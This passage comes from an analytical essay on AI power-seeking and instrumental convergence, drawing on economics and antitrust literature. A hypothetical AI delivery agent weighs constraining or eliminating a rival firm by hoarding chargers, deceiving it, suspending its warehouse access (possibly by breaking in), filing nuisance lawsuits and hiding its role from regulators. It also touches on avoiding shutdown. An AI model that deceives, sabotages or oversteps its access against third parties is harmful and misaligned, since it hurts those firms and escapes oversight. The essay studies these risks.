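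### From gaining power to taking it away

Tarsney's definition allows several agents to have absolute power at once. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each would accept whatever toppings anyone else suggested. Each friend could therefore bring about any order, and nobody would gain by silencing the others.

That changes when people want different things and won't give way. I can be sure of getting pineapple only if you can't veto it, so an agent that seeks power will also, to some extent, seek to disempower others. Tarsney finds this plausible but leaves open exactly when disempowering others is a convergent instrumental goal.

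A small example, not taken from any of these papers, partly answers the question. Two switches, each with two positions, determine which of four outcomes occurs. The agent's utility for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn independently. The agent sets the first switch, then a rival sees its position and sets the second.

If the rival opposes the agent, it always picks the worse of the two remaining outcomes for the agent. The agent should therefore choose the pair whose worse outcome is better. One time in three, its two best outcomes are in the same pair, and it gets the second best. Otherwise, it gets the third best. The second best of four random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 3/5, and the third best averages 2/5. So the agent's average result is (1/3 × 3/5) + (2/3 × 2/5), which is 7/15, or about 0.467.

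If the rival sets its switch at random, the agent chooses the pair with the higher mean and gets 37/60 on average, or about 0.617. If the rival shares the agent's goal, they reach the best outcome together, which averages 0.8.

If the agent can lock the rival out and set both switches itself, it always gets its favourite outcome, for an average value of 0.8. The last column of the table shows the results if locking the rival out subtracts 0.2 from the outcome's value to the agent.

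| The rival | Average result without a lockout | Average result with a free lockout | Gain | Goals for which a lockout costing 0.2 is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes the agent | 0.467 | 0.8 | 0.333 | 68% |
| Acts at random | 0.617 | 0.8 | 0.183 | 42% |
| Shares the agent's goal | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0% |

The agent can gain from locking out a rival that isn't hostile. Suppose the rival's preferences are unrelated to the agent's, and the agent knows what they are. The agent can then predict how the rival will respond to each position of the first switch and choose the position that leads to the outcome it prefers. It gets 2/3 on average, which is 0.133 less than it would get with the rival locked out. The agent gains from the lockout because the rival controls something that affects the agent's result and uses it for a different purpose.

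Locking the rival out is not worthwhile if the rival can do little to frustrate the agent's goal. Suppose the agent values the two outcomes on the left at 0.9 and 0.85, and the two on the right at 0.3 and 0.1. It goes left, where the rival can reduce its payoff only to 0.85. Locking the rival out would gain the agent 0.05 but lose it 0.2. If the outcomes on the left are instead worth 0.9 and 0.1, and those on the right 0.5 and 0.4, the agent goes right and gets 0.4. Locking the rival out would then gain it 0.5, well above the 0.2 it loses.

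This example favours convergence because setting both switches gives the agent complete control over the four outcomes. Even so, if disempowering a rival requires a moderate sacrifice, the agent has no reason to disempower an openly hostile rival for about a third of goals, or an unpredictable one for more than half. These proportions depend on the random numbers used and don't apply outside the example. More generally, locking out a rival with a different goal is "useful for almost any goal" when it requires no sacrifice, but this stops being true as the sacrifice grows.

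The example also assumes that the agent can do everything the rival can. Suppose instead that only the rival can tell the two positions of the second switch apart, so the agent would have to set it blindly if it acted alone. Locking out a rival with the same goal would then lower the average result from 0.8 to 0.617. Locking out an opponent would still help the agent, but by only 0.15 instead of 0.333. A rival's skills are therefore a reason to leave it some control, especially if the two goals are close.

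### Two agents on a grid

In 2022, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo extended Turner and colleagues' measure of POWER to two agents and ran experiments with it. One agent represents a human and the other an AI that learns much faster. The human first learns the best behaviour for each of many reward functions, with no AI present. The experimenters then freeze that behaviour and train the AI to respond to it as well as possible. Each agent's POWER is its average success over many pairs of reward functions.

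In the simplest experiment, two agents move around a three-by-three grid. Each can stand on any of the nine squares, which gives 81 joint positions, and the rewards depend on where both agents are. The centre square offers the most moves and the corners the fewest.

When the two agents always had the same reward function, their rewards had a correlation of 1, and so did their POWERs. The human had the most POWER when both agents were in the centre. The human did better when the AI had more options, because the AI would use them for their shared goal.

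Harris and Suo then made the two reward functions independent, with a correlation of 0, so that neither agent wanted the other to fail. The human still had the most POWER in the centre, but now it had more when the AI was stuck in a corner. In general, the human had less POWER when the AI had more options, while the AI had more. The two agents therefore had conflicting preferences about how many options the AI should have, even though their goals were unrelated.

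This fits the two-switch example, in which a rival with unrelated preferences leaves the agent worse off without meaning to. But in the grid results, the human, who is the slower agent, would gain from confining the AI. The results show that one agent's freedom can reduce the reward another can expect, but not that a powerful AI would gain by confining people. The design also creates some of the conflict by making each agent's reward depend on where the other stands. And the human never learns to adapt to the AI, so we can learn little from the experiment about evenly matched competitors, who would each adapt to the other.

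### Objections to convergence

Thorstad argues that Bostrom's definition conflates two claims: that certain things, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue them. The second doesn't follow from the first. Money would be useful to Thorstad, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it. Arguments for catastrophe need a third claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded.

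Of the five premises about rivals, Thorstad's objection mainly challenges premise 5, that nothing in the system's goals or limits rules the option out. It also bears on premise 4, that at least one option gains more than it costs, because harm to others may be one of the costs. The theorems don't refute this objection. Under Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third theorem, an agent's concern for others protects a region if that concern outweighs what the agent could gain there. Whether trained systems have that much concern is an empirical question.

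In a partial reply, Tarsney accepts that an agent might be averse to seeking power, and that we could then never be certain it would choose the more powerful position. But he argues that if we know nothing about the agent, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so power-seeking might still be more likely overall. This reply works only if we know nothing about the agent, and developers who train a system to avoid certain harms have some reason to expect an aversion, though they may be wrong about how far it extends.

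The objection also matters less for modest forms of rivalry. An agent would have to override almost everything else it might value to disempower humanity, but one with ordinary scruples might book a few extra chargers without hesitation.

Thorstad has also criticised the theorems, first in a working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and then in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. In the later paper, he points out that Turner and colleagues' argument is mostly about avoiding shutdown. A system that was already trying to disempower people would have reason to avoid being switched off, but that doesn't explain why it would be trying to disempower them. For competitors, the theorems don't establish premise 2, that the rival's activity lowers the result the system can expect. They show that more options are usually better for an agent, but not whether a rival's options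 make that agent worse off.

Thorstad's next argument is about counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either we have found an easy way to make AI systems harmless, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent would choose. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second answer, on which a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one sheep and another. But then it is no longer clear why we should draw any conclusions about shutdown from the theorem.

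Thorstad adds that an agent maximises its own values and is unaffected by shuffled versions of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. A shuffled version of his values would favour robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to his options would produce many more versions that favour crime, but he would be no more likely to commit a crime. Whether a system could easily have acquired other values depends on how it learned the ones it has, which the theorems don't model.

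These two arguments are strong against predictions made without knowing anything about a system's goal. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and Tarsney says he has given no reason to think that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random. But the arguments don't affect cases where we know the goal. We can check premise 2 for a profit-maximising delivery agent by looking at its customers and chargers, without counting the other goals it might have had.

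The philosopher Dmitri Gallow raises different doubts in *Instrumental Divergence*. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, he warns that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrificing anything, then it is useful by definition, and saying so is uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his results also make a substantive prediction about when an agent would sacrifice something or take a risk to gain power. He also mentions Nate Sharadin as a sceptic about convergence arguments more generally.

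Gallow's more important point for rivals, as Thorstad reports it, is that disempowering people may reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. This challenges premise 2, since a competitor may also be a customer, a supplier or a source of ideas, and it adds to the disadvantages weighed in premise 4. The two-switch example leaves this out because the rival there only interferes. How strong the objection is depends on what the agent does to its rival. Destroying the other delivery firm would end every possible deal with it, while taking its evening charging slots would leave most of them open.

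*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes that goal preservation belongs on the usual list of instrumental goals. It argues that an agent that gives up a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it has, because by then it no longer has that goal. If this is right, the delivery agent needn't treat a firm as an obstacle merely because the firm might buy the company and give the agent a new objective. The agent would still have reason to object to a firm that took its customers or chargers, since those losses would set back its current goal.

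## Ways to constrain a rival without destroying it

If an agent would gain from a rival being able to do less, it can constrain the rival without putting it out of business. Constraint lies between elimination and ordinary competition, which leaves the rival free to do everything it could do before.

Whether an act constrains a rival or eliminates it depends on how much business the rival can lose and still stay open. Suppose the other delivery firm carries 4,000 parcels a day and needs 2,500 to cover its rent and wages. Losing its evening charging slots might reduce its deliveries to 3,000 a day, which it would survive. If it lost the afternoon slots as well, it might fall to 2,000 and would then close within months. The agent can't see the firm's accounts, so it could eliminate the firm by accident.

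Constraining a rival is harder to distinguish from ordinary competition. *Weyerhaeuser and the Search for Antitrust's Holy Grail* (2007) points out that a company that cuts its prices or makes a better product also excludes its rivals from some sales, and nobody would want to forbid that.

### The no-economic-sense test

Competition lawyers have proposed telling the two apart by asking whether the act would be worth doing if it did not harm the rival. They call this the no-economic-sense test. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly*, a report the department withdrew in May 2009, discusses the test's strengths and weaknesses.

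Let *A* be what an act gains the agent if the rival can still do everything it could before, *B* the extra gain from the rival being able to do less, and *K* the cost. The agent has reason to act whenever *A* + *B* is greater than *K*, but the act passes the test only if *A* alone is greater than *K*. Booking up the charging stations fails, because *A* is zero, *B* is €12,000 and *K* is €8,000. Making the vans more punctual costs €6,000 and gains €13,000, so it passes. It passes even if every new customer came from the other firm, because that firm can still win them back.

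Chowdhury and Gürtler describe how, in the 1890s, John H. Patterson, the owner of the National Cash Register Company, employed salesmen who didn't have to sell anything. Instead, they followed rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and persuaded customers to cancel the orders they had just placed.

Other cases depend on the details:

- **Outbidding a rival for scarce chips.** Both delivery companies rent computer chips to plan their routes. If the last available block would save the agent €10,000 and costs €9,000, renting it passes. If the agent bids €12,000, it loses €2,000 unless it gains more than that from the other firm going without.
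- **Pricing below cost.** Carrying a parcel for €3 when it costs €4 fails if the agent can recover the money only by raising prices once the other firm has shrunk. It may pass if enough new customers would stay at the full price anyway.
- **Hiring away staff.** Suppose the agent hires the other firm's best dispatcher for €5,000 a month. If her work is worth €6,000 to the agent, the hire passes, however badly her old firm copes. If the agent pays her to stay at home, it fails.
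- **Lobbying for a burdensome rule.** The agent asks the city to require collision alarms, which its own vans already have. This fails if the agent's only gain is the other firm's expense, but it may pass if fewer collisions would lower the agent's insurance bill. The rule could be good for the city in either case, because the test measures only the agent's gain.

The test is least helpful when an act benefits the agent both by harming a rival and in other ways. The U.S. Department of Justice objected that the test could protect conduct that did tremendous harm to competition as long as the conduct earned $1 apart from that harm. If the dispatcher is worth €5,001 to the agent, hiring her passes the test even if her departure paralyses the other firm.

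Sometimes the two gains cannot be separated. Critics of the test cite exclusive dealing, where a customer agrees to buy from only one seller, because the seller benefits precisely from keeping the customer away from rivals. The test can also miss deception, since a false rumour may cost almost nothing to spread and so involve hardly any sacrifice.

The result can also depend on what else the agent could have done. Suppose it earns €1,000 from the chips but could have earned €3,000 by spending the money on a new van. Under one version of the test, renting the chips passes because it makes some profit that doesn't come from excluding the rival. Under another, renting the chips fails because the agent would have earned more from the van, the lawful alternative. The department didn't want courts to rely on the test alone, but thought an act that made sense only as a way to exclude a rival would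 be hard to defend. Failing the test is therefore stronger evidence that the agent is constraining a rival than passing it is that the agent is competing fairly.

The test is harder to apply to AI systems because it only works if we know the agent's goal. An agent that has learned to pursue market share might carry parcels at a loss even if that left the other firm as strong as ever. If we assumed it was pursuing profit, we could mistake its prices for an attack on that firm.

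### When there are several rivals

With only one rival, the agent's company picks up every parcel that the rival loses to another carrier. In the earlier example, these parcels were worth €1,200 a day. If there are two rivals and the unconstrained companies share the parcels equally, the agent's company gains only €600 a day. With four rivals it gains €300, so a constraint that costs €400 a day is no longer worthwhile.

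Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, describes sabotage as a "small number" phenomenon because harming one rival also benefits all the others, who contribute nothing to the effort. Chowdhury and Gürtler explain that working harder improves a contestant's chances against every opponent, while sabotaging one opponent improves them only against that opponent. Sabotage therefore becomes less attractive relative to honest effort as the number of rivals grows. Chowdhury and Gürtler also report simulations by Amegashie in which contestants in large contests spent nothing on sabotage.

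There is little direct evidence for this. Harbring and Irlenbusch found in a 2008 experiment that the number of contestants made no difference to sabotage, but each act of sabotage reduced every opponent's output. Konrad's argument depends on sabotage of one rival benefiting the others, which could not happen in that experiment. The delivery agent could also affect all its rivals at once, by booking every charger or getting a costly new rule adopted. An agent with many competitors may therefore have more reason to choose a broad constraint than to single out one firm.

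A competitor that singles out one rival is likely to choose a strong one. Most of the research in the survey finds that the most able contestants, who pose the greatest threat, face the most sabotage. A study of judo world championships found that lower-ranked competitors used more of the penalised defensive moves and that higher-ranked competitors faced more of them. The total number of these moves rose when a 2009 rule change let each competitor make one without a penalty.

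Retaliation can make sabotage less worthwhile. In laboratory experiments, people retaliated when others sabotaged them, and the threat of retaliation deterred some sabotage. But victims can retaliate only if they know who harmed them. An agent choosing between ways to constrain a rival therefore has reason to consider how visible each one is and how easily it could undo the damage if the rival fought back.

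### Hoarded capacity and exclusive contracts

An earlier version of Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey divides sabotage into making a rival's efforts less effective, raising their cost, and denying the rival resources. Booking up the chargers denies the other firm a resource, and requires only money and permission to book. The station operator can see that the vans never arrive, but the agent can cancel the bookings within minutes if anyone objects. The other firm can book earlier, ask the operator to limit reservations, or install its own chargers. If the other firm has to pay more to charge elsewhere, the agent has raised its rival's costs, which can be profitable even if the rival stays in the market.

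The agent could also build spare capacity of its own. Michael Spence argued in 1977 that companies keep idle capacity to deter newcomers. The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* explain that Avinash Dixit replied in 1980 that capacity deters a newcomer only if the company would really use it after the newcomer arrived. Suppose the agent buys 20 extra vans that it can't resell. Running them is then cheap, so a newcomer expects to compete with them and may decide not to enter. Buying 100 would deter newcomers no more than buying 20 if the agent would leave the other 80 parked. Unlike a charger booking, the purchase works because the agent can't easily reverse it.

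The agent could also sign contracts that keep suppliers or customers away from the other firm. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) gives examples from court records. Alcoa, the aluminium producer, had power companies promise not to supply rival aluminium makers. A newspaper, the Lorain Journal, refused to print advertisements from anyone who also advertised with its rival.

Lawyers and economists associated with the University of Chicago doubted that a seller could profit from using such contracts to keep rivals out. They argued that a monopoly price usually costs customers more than it earns the seller, so the seller couldn't afford to compensate them for giving up a cheaper alternative. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton replied in 1987 with a model in which a newcomer bears the cost. *Entry Deterrence and Predation* works through the model with numbers, which we can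 convert into euros for the delivery company.

Delivering a parcel is worth €8 to a shop and costs the agent €4. A newcomer may enter the market next year, and its cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to €8. Without a contract, the newcomer enters if its cost is below €4, and competition brings the price down to €4. If the newcomer stays out, the agent charges €8. The shop therefore gains €4 half the time, or €2 on average.

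The agent then offers a contract with a price of €6 per parcel and a fee of €4 if the shop switches. The shop still gains €2, so it has no reason to refuse. But the newcomer must now charge €2 or less, because the shop would also have to pay the fee. The chance of entry falls from 50 to 25 per cent, and a newcomer that could deliver for €3 stays out even though its costs are lower than the agent's. The agent's average profit per parcel rises from €2 to €2.50, because it either makes the delivery or collects the fee.

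*The Role of Contracts in Industrial Organisation Theory* (Bolton, 1986) contains an early version of the model, written with Aghion. It treats the switching fee as an entry charge that the buyer and seller set together. Their contract makes entry less likely but never blocks it completely, because they would rather collect the fee from a very efficient newcomer than keep that newcomer out. The newcomer can pay the fee on the buyer's behalf or wait for the contract to expire. A long contract with a low fee may therefore be a weaker barrier than a short one with a high fee.

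The barrier also depends on the agent and the shop sticking to their contract. If the newcomer with a cost of €3 arrives, the agent and the shop could lower the fee to €2.50. The newcomer could then charge €3.20, the shop would pay €5.70 in total instead of €6, and the agent would receive €2.50 instead of the €2 it makes on a delivery. *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract* (Spier and Whinston, 1995) shows that renegotiation alone undoes Aghion and Bolton's result, but that the result can return when the model includes investments that are worth most within the relationship.

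Rasmusen and colleagues answer the Chicago objection without a switching fee. Suppose there are 100 shops and a newcomer needs at least 15 to operate efficiently. If 86 have signed exclusive contracts, the newcomer can reach only 14 and stays away. A shop that expects enough others to sign therefore loses nothing by signing too, even if all the shops would be better off refusing together.

In another of their examples, a monopolist needs 90 signatures out of 100. Excluding the newcomer would earn it 10 per customer but cost each customer 14. Paying 14 to all 90 would cost 1,260 and bring in only 1,000. But the monopolist could approach the customers in turn and pay the first 70 a total of 980. The remaining 30 would then all sign for nothing, because they would know that it was now worth paying for the last 20 signatures if necessary, so refusing wouldn't save the newcomer.

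These contracts work best when customers can't coordinate. In *Naked Exclusion*, it is also possible that nobody signs because everyone expects the others to refuse. Bedre-Defolie and Biglaiser (2017), in *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry in Markets with Nonpivotal Buyers*, find that when each customer is too small to affect whether a newcomer enters, a seller can profitably use breakup fees to shut out a more efficient newcomer, however much more efficient it is. Keeping a newcomer out altogether is close to elimination. If only 50 shops have signed, the newcomer may still enter, but half the market is closed to it.

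### Dependence and access

The agent can constrain the other firm by luring it into cheap depot space, so that it comes to depend on the agent. This works only if the agent controls a supply that the firm can't quickly replace. The firm may not notice the danger until the terms change. It might then need a year to open new depots, though the agent could restore the old terms in a day.

Bolton discusses a similar problem, drawing on the economist Oliver Williamson. A buyer and seller may have many possible partners before they sign a contract, but once they have invested in equipment that is useful only for trading with each other, they are locked in. If something happens that the contract doesn't cover, each can try to exploit the other. Dependence can therefore be mutual. If the agent built its depots specially for the other firm, it needs the rent. The other firm can protect itself by fixing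 the terms in advance, or by keeping one depot of its own even if that costs more.

An agent can also constrain a rival by removing its access or permissions. Suppose the delivery company runs the software that all carriers use to enter a shared warehouse. The agent could suspend the other firm's account or let that firm in only at night. To do this, it would need control of the entry system, whether authorized or gained by breaking in, or influence over whoever controls it.

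The other firm would notice at once that its drivers couldn't get in, but it might not know why, because the suspension could look like a security measure or a penalty for breaking a rule. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that when a rule is subjective, a powerful party can distort it until punishment can't be told apart from sabotage. Their example is the Burmese military junta, which claimed to be punishing the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi when it detained her. The agent can restore access quickly, but that won't bring back the customers whose parcels arrived late. The other firm can appeal to the warehouse's owner or use another warehouse, and it would be in a stronger position if someone other than a competitor had to approve suspensions.

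### False information and legal complaints

False information leaves a rival with its vans, staff and permissions but makes it use them badly. If the agent persuades the rival that a large customer is about to move to the north of the city, the rival may rent a depot there that it doesn't need. To do this, the agent has to control or imitate a source the rival trusts.

Deception is the hardest constraint to see while it is working, because the firm thinks it is making its own decisions. Correcting the lie doesn't cancel a lease the firm signed because of it, and the firm may stop believing the agent even when the agent is telling the truth. The firm's best protection is to check important claims against independent sources. Withholding information can have a similar effect. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that when Microsoft ranked staff against one another, employees withheld information from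 colleagues to keep them from getting ahead.

Complaints and lawsuits take up a rival's staff time and money. To use them, an AI agent needs the right to complain and an authority that has to respond. The agent might draft in minutes a complaint that takes the rival's lawyers days to answer. The rival and the authority can see the complaint but may not be able to tell its purpose. The agent can withdraw it at any time, though the rival won't recover the hours it has already spent. The rival can ask for an early dismissal or try to recover its legal costs.

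Suppose a lawsuit costs the agent €8,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of winning €50,000. Its expected award is only €5,000, so it fails the no-economic-sense test unless the agent gains something else from the case, such as a ruling it can use later. But critics of the test note that the law may permit a costly lawsuit that fails it. A lawsuit can also harm a rival before anyone rules on it. A commentator quoted by the U.S. Department of Justice warned that litigation can outlast "the competitive moment that brought forth the rival". He was describing lawsuits against monopolists, but a monopolist's lawsuit against a newcomer could cause the same delay.

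### Dividing the market by agreement

The two delivery companies could agree that one will serve the north of the city and the other the south. Each would consent to the limit on its own business, and both could gain. Suppose the agent's company carries 6,000 parcels a day and the other firm 4,000, both at a margin of €2 per parcel. If each carries 5,000 after the agreement, and customers pay higher prices that raise the margin to €3 because the firms no longer compete, the agent's company's daily profit rises from €12,000 to €15,000 and the other firm's from €8,000 to €15,000.

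A constraint need not harm the rival. The no-economic-sense test fits this case only if we apply it to what the rival can do. The agent wouldn't give up its customers in the north unless the other firm stayed out of the south. The other firm has stopped operating in the south, but across the city as a whole it is only constrained.

Each company has to control its own conduct and be able to tell if the other is cheating. Customers may see only that one company has stopped offering to collect their parcels. Either company can end the arrangement by sending its vans into the other's territory. The company that receives the offer could refuse it, accept it and cheat, or report it to a regulator.

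The table compares the methods.

| Method | What the agent must control | Visibility | How easily it can be reversed | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoarding capacity | Money and a limited supply | High | Easily for bookings, slowly for purchases | Book earlier or build its own |
| Exclusive contracts | Something customers or suppliers want | High to those who sign | When the contract ends or the agent waives it | Pay the switching fee or wait |
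| Dependence | A supply with no quick substitute | Low until the terms change | Slowly, because the rival must rebuild | Keep a second source |
| Removing access | An entry system or the people who run it | High, but the motive may be unclear | Quickly, apart from lost business | Appeal or find another route |
| False information | A source the rival trusts | Low while it works | Past decisions may be permanent | Check independent sources |
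| Complaints and lawsuits | The right to complain | High, but the motive may be unclear | Easily, apart from money already spent | Seek early dismissal |
| Dividing the market | Its own conduct and a way to detect cheating | Low to customers | Either side can end it | Refuse, cheat or report it |

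## Why constraining a rival can pay better than eliminating it

Booking up the chargers or signing exclusive contracts can leave the other firm in business but with higher costs. A competitor in that position usually sells less and charges more, and the agent can profit from both. *Exclusionary Conduct, Effect on Consumers, and the Flawed Profit-Sacrifice Standard* (Salop, 2006) lists a competitor's exit as only one of the results that an excluding company may aim for. The company may also gain if its competitors raise their prices or cut their output.

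### How a rival's higher costs become the agent's profit

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models a market with one large company and many small ones. Each small company takes the market price as given and keeps producing until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. The large company then raises everyone's costs, for example by lobbying for a product standard. The small companies supply less at any given price, which leaves more customers for the large one, so it can charge more, sell more, or both.

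Whether it gains depends on how much its own costs rise. The strategy is sure to pay if, at the large company's present output, the price would rise by more than that company's average cost. Suppose the small companies' cost of producing one more unit goes up by *m*. The price then rises by roughly

*m* / (1 + *d* / ((1 − *s*) × *r*))

Here *s* is the large company's market share. A 1 per cent increase in price reduces customers' demand by *d* per cent and raises the small companies' output by *r* per cent.

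Suppose the delivery agent's company carries 60 per cent of a city's parcels and dozens of small couriers carry the rest, with *d* at 0.5 and *r* at 2. If a new safety rule adds 10 cents a parcel to the couriers' costs, the price rises by about 6 cents. The agent gains if the rule raises its own average cost by less than the price rise. If customers would stop sending parcels at the slightest price increase, *d* would be very large and the agent would gain almost nothing.

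Salop and Scheffman cite Oliver Williamson's analysis of a wage contract that covered the whole coal industry. The contract raised costs for all the mining companies, but most for the small ones, because they relied more on labour. The large companies had more machinery, so they could gain from the wage increase even though they also had to pay it.

Raising the other firm's costs can be profitable from the first day, so the agent needs no large reserves. In predatory pricing, by contrast, a company sells at a loss to drive a competitor out and hopes to recover the money afterwards. Suppose the agent loses €1 on each of its 6,000 daily parcels, and the other firm matches its price and loses €1 on each of 4,000. The agent loses €2,000 a day more than the other firm, and it gets nothing back unless the other firm leaves and nobody replaces it. A threat to raise the other firm's costs is also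 more credible than a threat of predatory pricing, because the agent would gain by carrying it out.

In *Cost-Raising Strategies*, Salop and Scheffman (1986) note that the American telephone company AT&T was held liable for denying long-distance competitors equal access to its local network, but not for predatory pricing. They also extend their model to companies too small to influence the market price, which can still gain when other companies' higher costs raise that price.

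Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, apply the idea to contracts with suppliers. They imagine an oil company that signs exclusive deals with many of the petrol stations in a region, so its competitors have to sell through the rest. If the remaining stations are few enough to collude, they can charge more for their services, which raises the competitors' costs. The oil company can then raise its own price without ever taking a loss. This works only if new stations are hard to open and the existing ones were too disorganised to collude before the deals.

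The competitors may not object to being constrained, because they can profit from it. If the oil company keeps its price high, they can raise theirs too, and Krattenmaker and Salop suggest that some would rather be "conscripted cartelists" than free competitors. In Salop and Scheffman's model, the small companies' profits can rise if the price goes up by more than their average costs.

### Criticism and evidence

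In *Exclusion and Efficiency*, the law professor Wesley Liebeler objected that nearly everything of value raises somebody's costs. His example was that Ford's costs are higher because it can't use a General Motors factory without permission, but if it could, General Motors' costs would be higher instead. In his view, a court therefore has to decide whose costs should rise, and the theory gives it no way to do so. He also accused Krattenmaker and Salop of ignoring most of the savings that exclusive arrangements can bring.

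Liebeler didn't deny that the strategy exists. In the late 1870s, three railroads fixed the price of carrying oil from western Pennsylvania, and Standard Oil policed the agreement. When one railroad took more than its share by secretly cutting prices, Standard Oil moved its own shipments to the others. In return, it received a rebate on both its own freight and its competitors' freight. Liebeler argued that courts would now condemn this as ordinary price fixing, so they didn't need a new theory to deal with it.

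Krattenmaker and Salop proposed a two-part test. A court should ask whether a contract unavoidably and significantly raises competitors' costs, and then whether this lets the company charge more than the competitive price. They expected few complaints to pass both parts. Salop (2017), in *The Raising Rivals' Cost Foreclosure Paradigm, Conditional Pricing Practices*, likewise insists that the effect on consumers matters, not the effect on competitors. Liebeler doubted that courts could ever identify the competitive price.

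This is mainly a dispute about what the law should forbid. Apart from the penalty, an agent that gains from a rival's higher costs has the same incentive to raise them whether or not a court would object. The theory would be more damaged if companies rarely manage to profit this way.

Scheffman came to doubt that companies raise their rivals' costs in practice. In *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, he and Higgins consider the theory logically valid, given its assumptions, but find no convincing evidence that such conduct has been a significant problem except where companies used the government to exclude competitors. They find this lack of evidence striking because companies harmed by such conduct usually know it and complain loudly.

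Scheffman had begun developing the theory while working at the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition and consumer protection agency. The agency suspected that the eight largest oil companies were buying too much crude oil to squeeze independent petrol sellers. The companies' documents were full of worries about the independents and hints about shutting them out. But the independents were growing, partly because the same companies were selling them surplus petrol.

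He later testified as an expert for JTC Petroleum, a road-surfacing company whose case fits the theory better. JTC accused its competitors of dividing up local road contracts and getting the makers of asphalt emulsion to stop supplying it. The makers said JTC was a poor credit risk, but they also refused to sell to it for cash. They charged JTC's competitors 3 to 18 per cent more than they charged similar companies in the next region, and the appeal court thought the extra could be payment for the boycott. The court let the case go to trial, but the remaining defendants settled, so no jury decided whether the boycott had happened. Scheffman saw no strong direct evidence of an agreement between the competitors and the emulsion makers.

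### A market with two companies

The theory shows that the rival need not leave, but not that the agent would want it to stay. We can compare the two outcomes using the Cournot model, a textbook model from economics. The arithmetic here doesn't come from any of the papers above.

Two companies, the agent and its rival, each choose how much to sell, and the price is 100 minus their total output. Each unit costs either company 10. If the rival sells *q*, the agent does best by selling (90 − *q*)/2, and the same rule applies to the rival. Both rules hold when each sells 30, so the price is 40 and each company makes a profit of 900.

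Now suppose the agent can raise the rival's unit cost.

| Rival's unit cost | Agent's output | Rival's output | Price | Agent's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| 25 | 35 | 20 | 45 | 1,225 | 400 |
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 1,600 | 100 |
| 55 | 45 | 0 | 55 | 2,025 | 0 |

Raising the rival's cost from 10 to 40 leaves it in business and increases the agent's profit from 900 to 1,600. Equal increases in the rival's cost add progressively more to the agent's profit. Going from 10 to 25 adds 325, while going from 40 to 55 adds 425, because by then the agent is selling more units at a higher margin. If weakening the rival cost nothing, the agent would therefore continue until the rival left the market.

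One possible reason is that each step costs more than the last. The first few charging slots may be easy to book, while the last few may require the agent to outbid everyone in the city. Suppose that raising the rival's cost by *x* costs the agent *kx*²/2, where a larger *k* means a more expensive constraint. The agent's net gain is

20*x* + *x*²/9 − *kx*²/2

If *k* is 1, the agent's best *x* is about 25.7, which gains it 257 and leaves the rival selling about 13 units. Forcing the rival out would take an *x* of 45 and gain the agent only 112.5. But if *k* is below 2/3, the agent does best by forcing the rival out.

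The agent may also face a penalty that applies only if the rival leaves. If *k* is 0.5, forcing the rival out gains the agent about 619. An expected penalty of 700 would turn that into a loss of 81, so the agent would stop just short of forcing the rival out. For example, if it raised the rival's cost by 44, the rival would sell less than one unit and the agent would still gain 611. A far smaller penalty would have the same effect, because taking the rival's remaining sales would add only about 8 to the agent's gain.

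Few real companies could survive on very few sales. Suppose the rival also has overheads of 100, which it stops paying if it closes. It will close once *x* passes 30, and the agent's profit then jumps from 1,600 to 2,025 at no extra expense. Even if *k* is 1, the agent now gains about 675 by forcing the rival out, compared with 257 from the best constraint that leaves it open. The agent would hold back only if the rival's departure cost it more than 418 in some other way. A rival with high overheads is therefore in more danger of elimination than it would be in the simpler version of the model.

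### Punishment and retaliation

A rival's closure may attract attention that its rising bills would not. If closure makes an investigation 20 percentage points more likely, and the fine would be 3,000, the expected cost is 600. That is more than the extra 418 the agent would gain by forcing the rival out, so it leaves the rival open. If the fine were 2,000, the expected cost would be 400, and the agent would force the rival out.

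The deterrent fails if nobody can trace the closure to the agent, or if the fine doesn't count against the agent's goal. It can also encourage elimination, which may be safer for the agent than constraint if regulators learn of misconduct mainly through complaints. Scheffman and Higgins observe that raising a competitor's costs is "likely to leave its fingerprints on a disadvantaged rival", and that such rivals are quick to sue. A rival that stays open can go on complaining for years, while one that has closed may have no money for lawyers and nobody left to collect the evidence.

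Whether the rival retaliates depends on what it still has to lose. At a unit cost of 25, it earns 400 and may not want to risk that in a fight. At 55 it earns nothing, so it has no profit to lose by suing, cutting its prices or sabotaging the agent's vans. Krattenmaker and Salop similarly argue that competitors will pay a supplier less to reject an exclusive deal if the deal harms them less.

Krattenmaker and Salop also expect the excluding company to win most such bidding contests. In their example, it would gain 100 from a deal that cost its competitors 50 and consumers 75. Competitors and consumers together could outbid it, but consumers are too scattered to contribute. In the two-company market without overheads, the agent could outbid its rival for a deal that eliminated the rival, since the agent would gain 1,125 and the rival would lose 900. Raising the rival's cost to 40 would gain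 the agent 700 and cost the rival 800. If a supplier were selling that constraint, the rival could outbid the agent to prevent it, so a milder attack isn't always easier to carry out.

Fear of retaliation is no reason to constrain a rival rather than eliminate it if the rival doesn't know who is responsible, can't retaliate, or would fight any constraint just as hard. A rival that survives may also recover and retaliate later, even if it now promises not to.

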